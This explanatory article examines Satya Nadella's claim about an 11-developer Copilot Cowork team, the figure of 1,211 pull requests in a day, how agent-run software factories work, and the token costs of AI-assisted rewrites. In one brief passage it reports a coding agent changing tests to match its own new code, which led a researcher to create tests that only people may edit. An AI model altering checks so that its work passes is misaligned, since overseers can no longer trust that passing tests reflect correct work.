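# Nadella's 11-developer Cowork team as a model for Microsoft's workforce

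## What Nadella said about the Cowork team

In November 2026, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive since 2014, gave two long interviews that touched on how artificial intelligence is changing the company's work. In the second, he held up the small team that develops Copilot Cowork as an example. He said its developers no longer write the product themselves and instead build a system that writes it. On December 2, a Fortune headline called the team his "template" for the whole of Microsoft, which had about 223,000 full-time employees on June 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Nadella Says AI Is Changing Teams Amid Exit Offer* (2026).

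On October 26 Microsoft had offered about 60,000 employees money and other support if they chose to leave, and both interviewers wanted to know why. So the public heard Nadella's remarks about how to organise a team of programmers as being about who would keep a job, and some of the coverage does not separate the two subjects.

Cowork is an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps rather than only answering questions. It does office tasks inside Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook. Its developers seem to have been building it around another company's models. When Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* appeared in June 2026, the interviewer could find no documentation of Cowork working with any models except those of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Missing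 documentation is weak evidence, and the situation may have changed since.

A repository stores a program's code and the history of its changes. A pull request is a proposed change to a repository, which people or automated tests check before someone merges or rejects it. Engineers used to write the code in their pull requests by hand. In what Nadella calls a software factory, agents write it. The engineers build and direct the factory, which consists of the agents, their instructions and the checks on their output. In 虎嗅网's *微软CEO 纳德拉深度访谈* (2026), a condensed Chinese translation of the first interview, he describes the change as a reversal in which code, once the engineer's input, becomes the output, and the engineer instead supplies requirements, specifications (written statements of what the software must do) and architecture documents.

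### Two interviews and an article

The first interview was for The Pragmatic Engineer, a software engineering podcast hosted by Gergely Orosz, a former Microsoft engineer. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella* that Orosz recorded it in Redmond a few hours before an outage hit Outlook on Thursday, November 12, and published it on Monday, November 16. The interview runs about an hour. Much of it is about software engineering, and the exit offer was one of many questions. Nadella conceded that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had caught Microsoft off guard in 2025 by moving programmers from the editor to the command line. He also discussed checking AI-written code, the slowdown in hiring juniors, and software factories in general. As an example of the last, he said the Windows team was building a process that starts with the record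 of a crash and ends with an automatically generated patch.

The second interview took place in New York on Wednesday, November 18, when Andrew Ross Sorkin questioned Nadella on stage at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference for business leaders. Here too the organisation of teams was a side topic. *Satya Nadella at DealBook* (Constantin, 2026) led with Nadella's warning that AI now finds flaws in software faster than companies can safely fix them, so more outages are likely. Nadella also apologised for Microsoft's outage the week before, which he blamed on an unrelated bug, and said that models whose reasoning nobody can read should be banned. The passage on Cowork comes just before the 28-minute mark of the official video, according to Christian Buckley, who writes about Microsoft 365 for its administrators and checked the recording for buckleyPLANET's *Satya's Software Factory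 Still Needs a Check* (2026). Sorkin had asked about agents and jobs, prompted by the exit offer.

Nadella made these remarks in November, on two occasions and to two quite different audiences, and the one about the "memo" came first. Arshad (2026) combined the two conversations in *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company*, published by Fortune on December 2. Arshad attributes the main quotations to the podcast or to the summit, so a careful reader can separate them. A hurried reader will probably think that Nadella made a single statement in December, in which he presented an 11-person team, complained that parts of the company had missed the point and told the doubters to leave.

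### "They don't build the product"

Buckley went back to the video because a quotation circulating on LinkedIn and X, about "just 11 developers" who had mastered AI, seemed too neat. Nadella's original wording was vaguer. In Buckley's paraphrase, Nadella said that in the last year a team like the one that builds Cowork "is like 11 developers". He then made the widely quoted remark that these developers build a software factory, and the factory makes the product. "They don't build the product," he said. He predicted that the same "level of indirection" would come to "all jobs".

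*Microsoft CEO explains why the company offered 60,000 employees buyouts* (2026), from the Seattle television station KIRO 7, quotes the same interview at greater length. Its version of the factory remark differs from Buckley's only in small details, such as a plural "products" at the end, so the wording is about as reliable as a quotation from speech can be.

The number is less certain. "Like 11 developers" could be an estimate, a comparison or just a habit of speech. Buckley takes it as a loose comparison of team sizes, and adds that nothing in the clip indicates that the Cowork team had shrunk to 11 people or replaced anyone. Later written reports replace "like" with "just" or "only". 凤凰网's *纳德拉解释微软自愿离职方案* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report that TechCrunch published on the day of the summit, gives the team "only" 11 developers. Arshad writes "just 11 developers" and links to TechCrunch.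 Faisal (2026), in *Nadella Explains Why Microsoft Asked 60,000 Employees to Quit*, uses the same phrase without a link. At least two of these three reports rely on TechCrunch, so their agreement is weak evidence for the figure. The word "just" may also lead readers to imagine that the 11 were left over from a larger team.

Faisal also changes Nadella's "indirection" to "level of direction." Indirection is a programmers' term for reaching something through an intermediary. In Cowork's case, the developers act on the factory, and the factory acts on the product. Faisal introduces the quotation by claiming that every employee who uses a computer will eventually direct AI agents instead of doing the work personally. The two ideas are close, since someone who directs agents also produces the result indirectly. But the change turns Nadella's description of where people stand in relation to the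 product into a remark about giving orders.

How much Nadella was predicting is less clear, because "all jobs" is very broad and he gave no date. The paraphrases are mostly narrower. Arshad describes a future that Nadella sees for much of the company, while 凤凰网's summary says similar changes may appear in more kinds of post. Buckley would read the phrase as an answer to Sorkin's question, about how a company of Microsoft's size will organise its work. That seems a reasonable guess at what Nadella meant, though his sentence has no such limit. He expected the indirection in all jobs, and did not mention team size in that sentence.

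The rest of what Nadella told Sorkin is consistent with this. He said people had first not believed that AI could ever write software, then asked "why do we need software engineers?", and then found that the profession was "very much alive" and would thrive, with a "new operating point" for how a team is organised and what an engineer does. He wondered how quickly "an incumbent" (an established company, as opposed to a start-up) could transform its work so that "the labor that is there today gets into this new configuration", in KIRO 7's transcription. The Cowork team illustrated that argument, which is about rearranging the people a company already has and does not include a forecast of how many engineers Microsoft will need. One can doubt the argument, and a chief executive who has just offered 60,000 people the chance to leave has good reason to put it gently.

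### The memo and the template

On the podcast, Nadella told Orosz he could not claim that "every part of Microsoft is sort of really got the memo", office slang for having heard about a change everyone is supposed to know about already, or that every part was transforming. Arshad quotes him as then telling anyone whose team leaves them feeling "stuck professionally" that "You can vote with your feet."

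The grammatical subject is "every part of Microsoft", so it is teams that have missed the memo, and the person who may vote with their feet is somebody stuck in one of them. The longer context in 虎嗅网's translation supports this reading. Nadella says there that he came up as an engineer and would hate to see his own career wasted in a team that was slow to change. He says someone in that position can go, but he would rather they stayed at the company, because Microsoft has plenty of other places for them. Constantin's report on the podcast also says he pointed to openings inside Microsoft.

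Arshad tells it differently in the Fortune article, suggesting that the exits may be happening because "not everyone at Microsoft" has got the memo, and that those who do not want to make the transition can take the package. Nadella had been talking about an employee held back by a resistant team, but in Arshad's version the person with reason to leave is the one who resists AI. There is some basis for this in Nadella's remarks at the DealBook summit. KIRO 7 reported that he acknowledged there that not every employee will want to change how they work, and called this part of the thinking behind the offer. He may well hold both views. But the memo sentence comes from the podcast, not the summit, and on its own it does not accuse anybody of reluctance.

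Nadella's answer on layoffs has been interpreted in an even wider range of ways. Orosz asked whether the exit offer was a prelude to them. Nadella replied that the offer was mostly about giving staff more agency, and added that he wished he could tell people "it'll all be the same", but he could not. Constantin thought this didn't answer the question. Arshad took it as a refusal to rule out deeper cuts. The editors' summary in 虎嗅网 describes the offer as more than a prelude to layoffs, which sounds much more reassuring than anything in the English quotations. Constantin's reading is the safest, because Nadella promised change without saying in which direction.

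"Template" is Fortune's word, used in the headline and a subheading. In the body of the article, Arshad writes, a little more mildly, that Nadella held the team up as a model for what a reimagined team could look like. Nadella uses neither "template" nor "model" in the remarks Arshad quotes. The 223,000 in the headline is Microsoft's headcount from June. On the podcast, Nadella said that "the 200,000 people at Microsoft and growing" would "have to be configured in different ways".

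"Template" is defensible as shorthand, since Nadella did use the Cowork team to illustrate something he expects everywhere. But the word also implies copying the team's size, and readers are likely to compare the numbers when a headline puts 11 beside 223,000. Nadella doesn't propose teams of 11 for the finance department or for Windows in any of the quoted remarks.

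## What the figure of 11 developers counts

Sixteen days before Nadella spoke at the DealBook Summit, Microsoft had published a different number for the Cowork team. Bas Brekelmans, the Microsoft engineer who started the project, wrote in *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026) that nine engineers had merged 1,211 pull requests into the main branch of Cowork's backend on October 21. The backend is the code that runs on servers, and the main branch is the version the team treats as current. Microsoft had also given the number as nine in July, when it wrote in *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) that the "core team" had grown from three engineers at the start to nine at general availability, the release to all customers after previews and trials.

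The team may well have grown from nine developers to 11 by mid-November, since it tripled in its first months. Nadella may also have counted people whom Brekelmans left out, such as developers who work on the interface or who merged nothing on October 21. Or "like 11 developers" may have been a rough number from memory. Microsoft does not seem to have explained the difference. Nine is the safer figure for discussing output, because Brekelmans tied it to a date and to one part of the program.

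The word "core" matters more than the gap between nine and 11. Microsoft wrote in the same sentence that "many employees have contributed to Cowork", but did not say how many or what they did.

### From an empty repository to a release

Brekelmans puts the first commit (a saved change to the code) in January 2026 and the worldwide release about four and a half months later. Microsoft announced the release on June 16 in *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026), and the independent analyst Mary Jo Foley gave the same date in *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing* (2026). Four and a half months before June 16 is about February 1, but in a spring interview for Microsoft Teams Insider's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork Explained with Bas Brekelmans, Software Engineer at Microsoft*, Brekelmans dated the start of the present code to "mid to late January".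 The interval was therefore probably a little longer, up to about five months.

Customers had access well before June, and a limited set was already testing the product when Microsoft announced it on March 9 in *Copilot Cowork*. Microsoft opened it to members of Frontier, its early-access programme, on March 30, in a second announcement also headed *Copilot Cowork*. The technology site Neowin reported the same sequence in *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork now generally available with usage-based billing*. In June Microsoft described the Frontier preview as three months long, a harmless rounding of the 11 weeks from March 30 to June 16, and the timetable is otherwise accurate.

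The "empty repo" that Brekelmans describes needs further qualification. He told Microsoft Teams Insider that he and his colleagues had considered such a product as early as October 2025 but set it aside because the models were not good enough yet. He called the January start a reboot. In mid-January, Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, its own agent for office work, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic's AI*. Jared Spataro, a Microsoft marketing chief, told Kahn that Anthropic had helped "show us practically what it could look like". The repository may have been empty, but the engineers had a working example of the product almost from the first day.

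After the June release, the team moved Cowork's runtime, the software that executes its tasks, from the programming language Python to Rust while customers were using it. Brekelmans described the move in the past tense on November 2, so it happened within four and a half months of the release.

### 1,211 pull requests in a day

The 1,211 pull requests come to about 135 for each of the nine engineers, or one merged change every 3.6 minutes of an eight-hour day without breaks. Using Nadella's figure of 11 instead gives 110 each, or one every 4.4 minutes. Even if the agents worked around the clock, each of the nine engineers would still have had a new change to account for about every 11 minutes.

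No one could have read all of these changes carefully. If reading one properly takes ten minutes, a modest allowance for code somebody else wrote, an engineer who did nothing else for eight hours would get through 48. Nine engineers would get through 432, a little over a third of the day's total, and would have no time left to write the specifications the agents work from.

The size of the changes also matters, and another Microsoft project offers a rough guide. Microsoft's .NET team, which maintains a widely used platform for running programs, tried a coding agent on its main repository for ten months and merged 535 of the agent's pull requests. These added more than 95,000 lines and removed 31,000, an average of about 235 changed lines each. If Cowork's changes were of similar size, each engineer's share on October 21 was nearly 32,000 lines, or 66 a minute. The changes may have been much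 smaller, in which case a person could at least have glanced at most of them. Brekelmans writes that the engineers concentrated on the riskier changes and on disputed cases, while automated checks and reviewing agents examined every change.

Pull requests have no standard size, so these counts don't show that the Cowork team did more than twice as much work in a day as the .NET team's agent did in ten months. *Rendering huge pull requests in the GitHub Copilot app* (Gimeno, 2026) describes how engineers at GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, rebuilt part of an app so that it could open a pull request of a million lines. A pull request can also correct a single character. On the podcast, Brekelmans gave an example of a typical small problem. Cowork received a user's list of email folders in two pages but did not look at the second, so it missed the 11th folder. Fixing that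 might take one pull request, or several if the engineers prefer small steps.

The count therefore measures activity, and a team can double it by splitting each change in two without altering the product. If one agent merges a mistake and another repairs it, the count rises by two, but the product is no better for the customer. Making many small changes can be good practice because they are easier to test and undo. A high count does show that the team's systems can accept changes quickly, but not how many of those changes were needed.

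The count of merged changes comes from a single day, October 21. Brekelmans chose that day for the article's headline, so it was probably busier than average. At that rate, the developers would merge more than 25,000 changes in a month of 21 working days, which may or may not be normal for this team. A large rewrite such as the move to Rust could also produce bursts of mechanical changes. Brekelmans warns that the team's practices "aren't a recipe for matching our PR count".

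### Whose work is in Cowork

The largest contribution from outside the team came from Anthropic. Spataro told Kahn that Cowork used Anthropic's Claude model for its reasoning and the same "agentic harness" as Claude Cowork. A harness is the software around a model that lets it operate other programs and limits what it may do, so Anthropic supplied much of the software that turns the model into an agent, as well as the model itself. Microsoft similarly wrote in March that it had integrated "the technology behind Claude Cowork". The Frontier version also came with some of Claude's skills, which are reusable instructions for particular kinds of task.

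The dependence may have lessened since. In the spring, Brekelmans told Microsoft Teams Insider that Cowork could also run on the harness of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, and that the team was considering its own harness, better suited to the cloud. Microsoft said that at the June release Cowork still ran on Anthropic's models, and only customers in Frontier could choose OpenAI's GPT 5.5. Stratechery likewise found no documentation for other models that month. Microsoft also promised a cheaper model of its own, Cowork 1, within weeks.

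Other groups at Microsoft supplied much of the rest. Cowork reaches a user's mail, calendar and files mostly through Graph, an existing set of programming interfaces to Microsoft 365. Its context comes from Work IQ, which draws on a person's emails, documents, meetings and chats. Its records go into Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, where a customer's administrators can search and retain them. Spataro's case for buying Microsoft's agent rather than Anthropic's rested largely on this integration, since Cowork runs in the cloud inside the customer's own Microsoft 365 environment, under the data protection the customer already has. The nine engineers had to connect Cowork to these systems but did not have to build them.

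At release, Cowork also had nine plugins from partners, including the legal AI company Harvey and the financial data company Morningstar, and connections to Microsoft's Dynamics 365 business software. The headcounts of 11 and nine cover only developers or engineers, so they exclude designers, product managers, salespeople and support staff. Microsoft's announcements mention some of their work, including customer meetings and cost tests run by internal teams, but Microsoft gives no headcount for them. The published figures therefore don't show how many people it takes to make and sell Cowork.

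The team still did substantial work. Every Microsoft 365 product depends on other groups, and a conventional team of 50 could have used the same Claude models and Graph. The engineers also had hard problems to solve. Brekelmans gave the example of an agent that has drafted an email and is waiting for the user's permission to send it. The user may answer in a minute, next week or never. Microsoft does not want to keep a virtual machine running all that time, so the system has to shut it down and later restore it with the request intact.

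The figure of 11 is best compared with the number of engineers the same job, on the same foundations, would have taken without agents. Microsoft wrote that the team's speed and scale "would have been impossible with traditional engineering workflows", but offered no such comparison. Some of the speed probably also came from the developers' experience, and the headcount does not show how much. Brekelmans joined Microsoft in 2014 and had worked on chatbots and agents for about six years before Cowork, and he described many of his colleagues as "very well seasoned backend engineers".

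### Evidence from outside Microsoft

Almost all of these figures come from Microsoft, which sells Cowork and also sells coding tools to companies that want to work this way. Brekelmans' article appeared in a Microsoft publication. An engineer is unlikely to invent a count of pull requests that colleagues can look up, but Microsoft chose which numbers to publish.

Microsoft reported in June that more than half of the Fortune 500 were using Cowork. A company could presumably count as a user if a handful of its employees had tried the preview. Microsoft also reported that Cowork was 30 to 40% cheaper per prompt than Claude Cowork. Its own staff ran that test, using 12 prompts and 125 runs, and calculated Microsoft's costs from internal logs but Anthropic's from public prices. In July, Microsoft cited the result right after praising Cowork's ability to use several models, although both products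 in the test had run on the same model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

Two independent sources, Foley and Neowin, confirm the release. On May 7, Duke University's technology office announced in *Cowork now available in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) that its users had access to the product. A large institution was therefore offering Cowork during the preview, though the announcement doesn't show how many people there used it. Tom Arbuthnot, an outside user who hosts the podcast Microsoft Teams Insider and also has access to Anthropic's version, called Cowork "a real big jump" in what he could do. At his request, it had set up meetings and sent him a daily summary of his diary. His podcast is independent of Microsoft, but he is a Microsoft specialist who was talking to the product's lead engineer, and a few successful tasks are a small sample.

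Outside evidence is weakest on Cowork's reliability. There seems to be no independent measurement of how often it fails at a task or makes a mistake that its user doesn't notice. For a team that can merge more than a thousand changes in a day, such a measurement would be far more informative than the number of changes. The share of the 1,211 changes that the engineers later had to reverse would be a useful start.

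## How the team builds software with agents

The Cowork team could merge so many changes in a day because it uses a software factory. Engineers who run such a factory also have to maintain it. When a bug gets through, they fix it and then look for the missing instruction or check that would have stopped it, so that the next agent doesn't make the same mistake.

On the podcast, in remarks translated by 虎嗅网, Nadella described what he had noticed while watching Microsoft's own teams. He said code now takes little effort to produce, so the value lies in the specifications and the architecture. Verification (checking that the code does what it should) has become the demanding part. A model should review code written by a model from a different family, because models in the same family may share weaknesses. Records from the live product should lead directly to fixes, which the factory then tests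 and releases.

He compared the change to programmers' move from writing assembly language, the instructions of a particular processor, to using compilers, which produce those instructions for them. The comparison describes the engineer's new position well, but it overstates how reliable agents are. A compiler follows fixed rules, and programmers rarely need to inspect its output. An agent given the same specification twice may write two different programs, and one of them may be wrong.

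A factory also differs from earlier ways of programming with AI. In code completion, which is how GitHub Copilot began, a model suggests the next few lines to a programmer as they type, and they accept or reject each suggestion. An engineer who prompts a single agent hands over a whole task, but still reads the result and corrects it in conversation. Much of what the engineer learns stays in that conversation or in the engineer's head. In a factory, the correction goes into the repository as a rule, a test or a document, and it applies to every later agent's work.

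Some engineers go further and let agents release software that no person has reviewed. They call this a dark factory, after plants that can run with the lights off because nobody works inside. People still review some of the changes to Cowork, so its factory is not dark.

Giving everyone agents does not by itself speed up delivery. *Building an Autonomous Engineering Org* (Jones, 2026) describes how 3,500 engineers at the payments company Block were already using AI, but features were not reaching customers any faster. To change that, Block had to prepare its repositories for agents, automate review and give the agents context spanning several services.

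The term "software factory" is much older than agents. Hitachi opened one in Japan in 1969, hoping to bring manufacturing discipline to programming through standard methods and close measurement. In 2004 two Microsoft architects, Jack Greenfield and Keith Short, published the book *Software Factories*, in which developers assemble similar programs from reusable parts and generate some of the code from models of the design. People still did most of the programming in both, so Nadella is applying the term to a new division of labour.

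### One change, from request to release

To fix the bug that made Cowork miss a user's 11th mail folder, an engineer would start with a specification. It might require Cowork to fetch every page of the folder list, describe a test with a mailbox of more than ten folders, and rule out any fix that requires new access to the user's mail.

GitHub's *Agent-driven development in Copilot Applied Science*, by the researcher Tyler McGoffin, describes the next steps in more detail, from a smaller project. McGoffin first works out a plan with the agent. The plan must include tests and documentation changes, and the agent updates the documentation before writing any code so the new text can guide the work. He gets better results from long, conversational descriptions of a problem than from short commands.

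The agent then writes the code on its own. A second agent reviews it, the first responds to the comments, and they repeat this until the reviewer has no more relevant comments. McGoffin looks at the change himself only after that.

The Cowork team differs at this last step because its engineers focus on risky and disputed changes. A fix for the missing folder would probably go through without anyone reading it closely, but a fix that also changed what Cowork may do with a user's mail should not. Brekelmans writes that agents could propose changes but "could not decide what was allowed to happen". That limit matters more than how many people read the code, because a person set the rules that let routine changes pass.

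### The team's practices

Brekelmans says the team did not plan to work this way. Every few weeks the agents improved, some part of the process stopped working, and the engineers changed it. These changes led to six practices, which cover how the engineers specify work, keep agents within boundaries, test the checks themselves, preserve what they learn, arrange the code for parallel work and limit automated loops.

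An OpenAI team that began five months before Cowork ran into the same problems and documented its solutions in detail. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build an internal product without writing any of the code by hand. Cowork's engineers may have solved some of these problems differently, but the account gives a good idea of the daily work.

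At first the OpenAI engineers worked more slowly than they had expected, which Lopopolo blames on the specifications and tools rather than Codex's ability. Codex lacked what it needed to work towards a broad goal, so the engineers broke each goal into smaller pieces, such as design, code, review and tests, and had it build those first. When it failed, they asked what it was missing and had it write that. For complex work they kept written plans in the repository, with a log of progress and decisions, so an agent could resume the work without anyone explaining it again.

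A team can keep agents within boundaries by writing instructions or by making forbidden actions impossible. The OpenAI team relied heavily on the second method. It divided each area of the program into layers and allowed code to depend on other layers in only one direction. A linter, a program that scans code for violations, blocked anything else, and its error messages included instructions for fixing the violation. Within those limits, the agent could choose how to write the code. After McGoffin noticed an agent changing tests to match its new code, he created a protected set of tests that only people may update.

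Nadella would apply the same caution to agents in general. In podcast remarks selected by 虎嗅网, he says agents are becoming more capable and less reliable, so designers should separate an agent's intelligence from its permission to act. This matters both for the agents the Cowork engineers use and for the product they are building, which is itself an agent with access to people's mail.

Agents need a written record of what the team learns because they start each task with only the information they can find. An engineer may remember from last month's meeting why the team rejected a design, but an agent will miss that decision if it exists only in a chat thread. Lopopolo's team first tried putting everything into one large instruction file. The file left agents less room for the task, went out of date and gave every rule the same weight. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that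 points to other documents, and a separate agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code.

Agents also copy bad habits because they follow patterns already in the repository. For a while the OpenAI engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. They later wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents search for violations and propose fixes, most of which a person could review in under a minute. McGoffin likewise reports spending most of his time on his project renaming and reorganising code, writing documentation and adding tests. Little of this skilled work would show up in a count of new features.

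Agents working in parallel can make conflicting changes, a problem that a team of nine programmers typing by hand would hardly notice. If 1,211 changes arrive evenly over 24 hours, about 50 land while an agent works on a one-hour task, and any of them may alter the code it started from. When two agents edit the same lines, someone or something has to reconcile the results. Clear boundaries between parts of the program make these conflicts rarer. Lopopolo says that early on, his team needed the kind of architecture companies usually put off until they have hundreds of engineers. The team also gave each change its own running copy of the product, so agents could test their work without disturbing one another.

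Loops need limits because of how the review procedure works. If a writing agent and a reviewing agent respond to each other until both approve the result, they may run for hours and may approve the wrong thing. Lopopolo's team regularly let a single run continue for more than six hours, often overnight. AI Engineer (2026), in its write-up of a conference talk, describes a cruder version in which someone gives an agent a task, lets it use tokens for eight or nine hours and hopes for something useful.

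Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, asked Claude Code for a database extension in one sentence that contained an accidental "delete". The run was open-ended, and more than 12 hours later he had what appeared to be a complete implementation of a query language. He could not feasibly review the code, and he wondered how valuable it was when he had made it on a whim. A limit on time or spending would have stopped the run sooner, but it would not have settled whether he wanted the program, which is a question for the specification.

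### GitHub's move to Rust

Brekelmans presents the Cowork runtime's move from Python to Rust as the project that tested all six practices together. Rust produces fast programs, and its compiler rejects many kinds of mistake before the program can run, which is useful when agents write the code. GitHub made a similar move with the GitHub Copilot runtime in 2026 and published its numbers. That runtime may well be the harness that Brekelmans said in the spring Cowork could also run on.

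The Copilot runtime manages an agent's sessions, tools and calls to models. Microsoft's code editors and Copilot's command-line program use it. It was written in TypeScript until Stephen Toub, an engineer best known for his work on .NET, led its conversion to Rust. Toub (2026) reports in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that the Rust version has 800,000 lines of production code. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

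If all the code came in through those pull requests, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each. GitHub merged about nine a week. At its October 21 pace, the Cowork team would merge 128 in two and a half hours, another sign that pull request counts are hard to compare between teams.

Downie (2026) explains in *Making the migration affordable* that Toub replaced the TypeScript a piece at a time instead of building a complete replacement and switching over at the end. The existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the program as a user would, ran against the new code throughout. An interface between the two languages let the old and new parts work together, so GitHub could keep releasing the product during the conversion.

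Toub divided the work among agent sessions to speed it up. One session could start others, and each had its own branch and copy of the files. He used 15 child sessions for the part of the runtime that coordinates sessions. Downie, who once moved his own blogging software to a newer platform by hand, can see how this approach would have helped him, but he is "honestly not sure that is how my brain is built". Somebody still has to keep the whole design in mind and fit the pieces together.

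The gradual method kept GitHub's new code inside the product that everyone else was working on, whereas a copy made outside the project would have started to fall behind on the first day. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, pointed out this problem in November. Willison quotes his response to people who had used agents to rewrite curl in Rust. In the little over three weeks that the agents worked, Stenberg's project merged more than 300 changes, including about 200 bug fixes that none of the rewrites had.

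GitHub also kept each step small enough to test on its own. Julien Danjou, whose company Mergify moved a command-line tool to Rust one command at a time, criticizes merging a million lines at once because the tests pass: "That's not merging code, it's merging hope." Mergify's tool was small, so this caution added weeks rather than years. GitHub's pull requests were still very large by ordinary standards, and Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all 800,000 lines.

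Milan Jovanović, who teaches software architecture, wrote his article partly to correct the headlines. GitHub had promoted the project on X as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović admits he is "not innocent here either", since the title of one of his own videos combined one engineer, $120,000 in tokens and 800,000 lines. He says the claim is true in a narrow sense because Toub drove the project, but teammates reviewed the work and built the bindings that let programs in other languages use the runtime. Downie adds that other engineers contributed to the builds and helped connect the old code to the new. Toub is more careful than GitHub's post, saying that "primarily" a single developer did it while the rest of the team went on extending the product.

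The 14.5-week figure also excludes a lot of human work. The people who wrote the TypeScript runtime had already decided what it should do, so Toub's agents did not need to. A port starts with a working program and its tests, which together make up an unusually complete specification, and an agent can check whether its version behaves like the original. The Cowork engineers had this advantage when they moved their own runtime to Rust, but much less of it in January, when the repository was empty.

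The new runtime seems to be an improvement. In GitHub's benchmarks, it ran three to six times as fast as the old one as a separate program, and six to 21 times as fast inside the program using it. Running it inside the other program was still optional in early October. Toub says the project "would have taken a whole team of developers a year or two" before agents. He is well placed to judge, but this is an estimate, because nobody did the project without agents.

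### Small teams at other companies

Like Cowork, the OpenAI team began with an empty repository and about three engineers. After five months, it had roughly a million lines of code and had merged some 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 a day per engineer. Lopopolo estimates that the work would have taken ten times as long by hand.

The Cowork team's achievement is more impressive because Microsoft sold Cowork to customers worldwide within about five months, whereas OpenAI's product had hundreds of users inside the company and some outside testers. The OpenAI team could take more risks because a failure would mostly inconvenience colleagues. Human review was optional, agents often merged their own changes, and the engineers let few checks hold up a merge because they found mistakes easy to correct. Microsoft could not sensibly copy that policy for software that reads customers' mail. Lopopolo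 also acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether the architecture of a program built this way will stay coherent over several years.

Anthropic has an even more extreme case in Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, moved it from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, adding more than a million lines. According to Willison's summary of the method, Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the old and new versions, and they contained a million assertions (checks on what the program should do). Claude wrote the code, and other runs of Claude looked for faults in it. Sumner watched the output for most of the 11 days. When he found a problem, he usually had Claude change the process that generated the code instead of fixing the code by hand.

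The port went into Claude Code in June, and Sumner reported that "barely anyone noticed". Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy. So the port worked well enough for a product that very many people use every day, which is better evidence of its quality than any count of lines of code.

The Bun port is weaker evidence that agents let one person replace a large team. In Bun's own account of the port, Sumner says he wrote the first version alone in a year, before language models could help. He was already an exceptionally productive programmer. The same problem applies to the Cowork team's senior engineers and to Toub. In each case, a company gave powerful agents to people who already knew how to design large systems, so none of these cases shows what an average team would do with the same tools.

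Microsoft, GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell coding agents or the models behind them, so they have more to gain from a spectacular number than Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software. Honeycomb's account is more modest. Fong-Jones (2026) says in *30 to 70 PRs a day* that the figure in the title is for the busiest weekday, not an average. Honeycomb was following Intercom, a customer-service software company that aimed to double its output, "not a 10x goal", and did so after changing how its engineers were organised. Honeycomb had not yet matched Intercom's automatic approval of changes. Doubling output would be a large gain for most companies, and it is probably a better guide to what an existing engineering department can expect than the experience of three people starting with an empty repository.

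### What the tokens cost

A small team that uses agents pays for model use as well as salaries. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of one, for both what a model reads and what it writes. GitHub's port cost about $120,000 in tokens, or 15 cents per line of Rust.

Sumner's figures for Bun show where such money goes. Before the merge, the agents wrote 690 million tokens and read 5.9 billion that the system had to process afresh. They read another 72 billion from a cache of text the model had already processed, which costs much less. In all, they read more than 100 tokens for every one they wrote. This cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or $15,000 a day over 11 days. A line of code might take ten or 15 tokens, so the million lines that Sumner merged account for only about 2% of what the agents wrote. The rest presumably went on reasoning,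 reviews, drafts and repairs.

These sums seem small compared with the cost of doing the same work by hand. Anthropic's guide to large migrations says that moving a million lines to another language used to cost $3 million to $4 million over four years, and now costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Anthropic sells the tokens, but an independent comparison also suggests large savings. The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* cites the software company Sentry, where around ten engineers took a year and a half to convert 95,000 lines to TypeScript in 2021. The newsletter estimates that this cost $2 million to $4 million, at $300,000 a year for each engineer. By comparison, it says a recent migration at Asana, which makes project-management software, reportedly cost $12,000.

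The cost was $21 to $42 a line at Sentry. At GitHub it was about 25 cents a line, including Toub's time at the same $300,000 a year but not his teammates' time. The gap is too large to be explained by accounting differences, but measuring by line exaggerates it because agents can produce a lot of lines. The curl rewrites turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 of Rust. The two conversions were also different kinds of work.

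GitHub didn't necessarily save the difference, either. The Pragmatic Engineer observes that engineers tend to produce such estimates for projects they don't want to do, and that a migration lasting years would have been a bad idea whether it cost $1 million or $5 million. Toub makes a similar point when he says agents "made an entire category of project feasible". If GitHub would otherwise have kept the TypeScript, it spent an extra $120,000 and got a faster program. That may have been well worth the money, even if it didn't reduce payroll.

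The port suggests a rough estimate of what tokens would add to the Cowork team's costs. At $300,000 a year, Toub's pay for the 14.5 weeks would be about $84,000, less than the cost of the tokens. At the same rate of use, a full year of tokens would cost about $430,000. For nine engineers, that would be $3.9 million in tokens on top of $2.7 million in pay. The $6.6 million total would pay for 22 engineers working without agents.

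The real figure could be far from this. A port is unusually intensive work, a team may use fewer tokens in a quiet month, and Microsoft may pay less than the public price, particularly where it runs the models in its own data centers. But Cowork's engineers merged many more changes per person on October 21 than GitHub did on any ordinary day of the port, and each change went through at least one reviewing agent. If the estimate is even roughly right, a team of nine with agents costs as much as a conventional team more than twice its size, and it has to produce more than that larger team would to save the company money.

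## Checking work that no person reads in full

A team that spends this much on tokens saves money only if its changes work, and people take longer to check that than agents take to write the code. In Engineering Enablement's *How Microsoft sees engineering bottlenecks changing with AI*, Tim Bozarth, a Microsoft vice president in charge of developer tools, estimates that writing and operating software used to take more than 90% of engineers' time. On the teams furthest ahead with agents, planning and validation are now the slow parts, and he expects that to last for several years.

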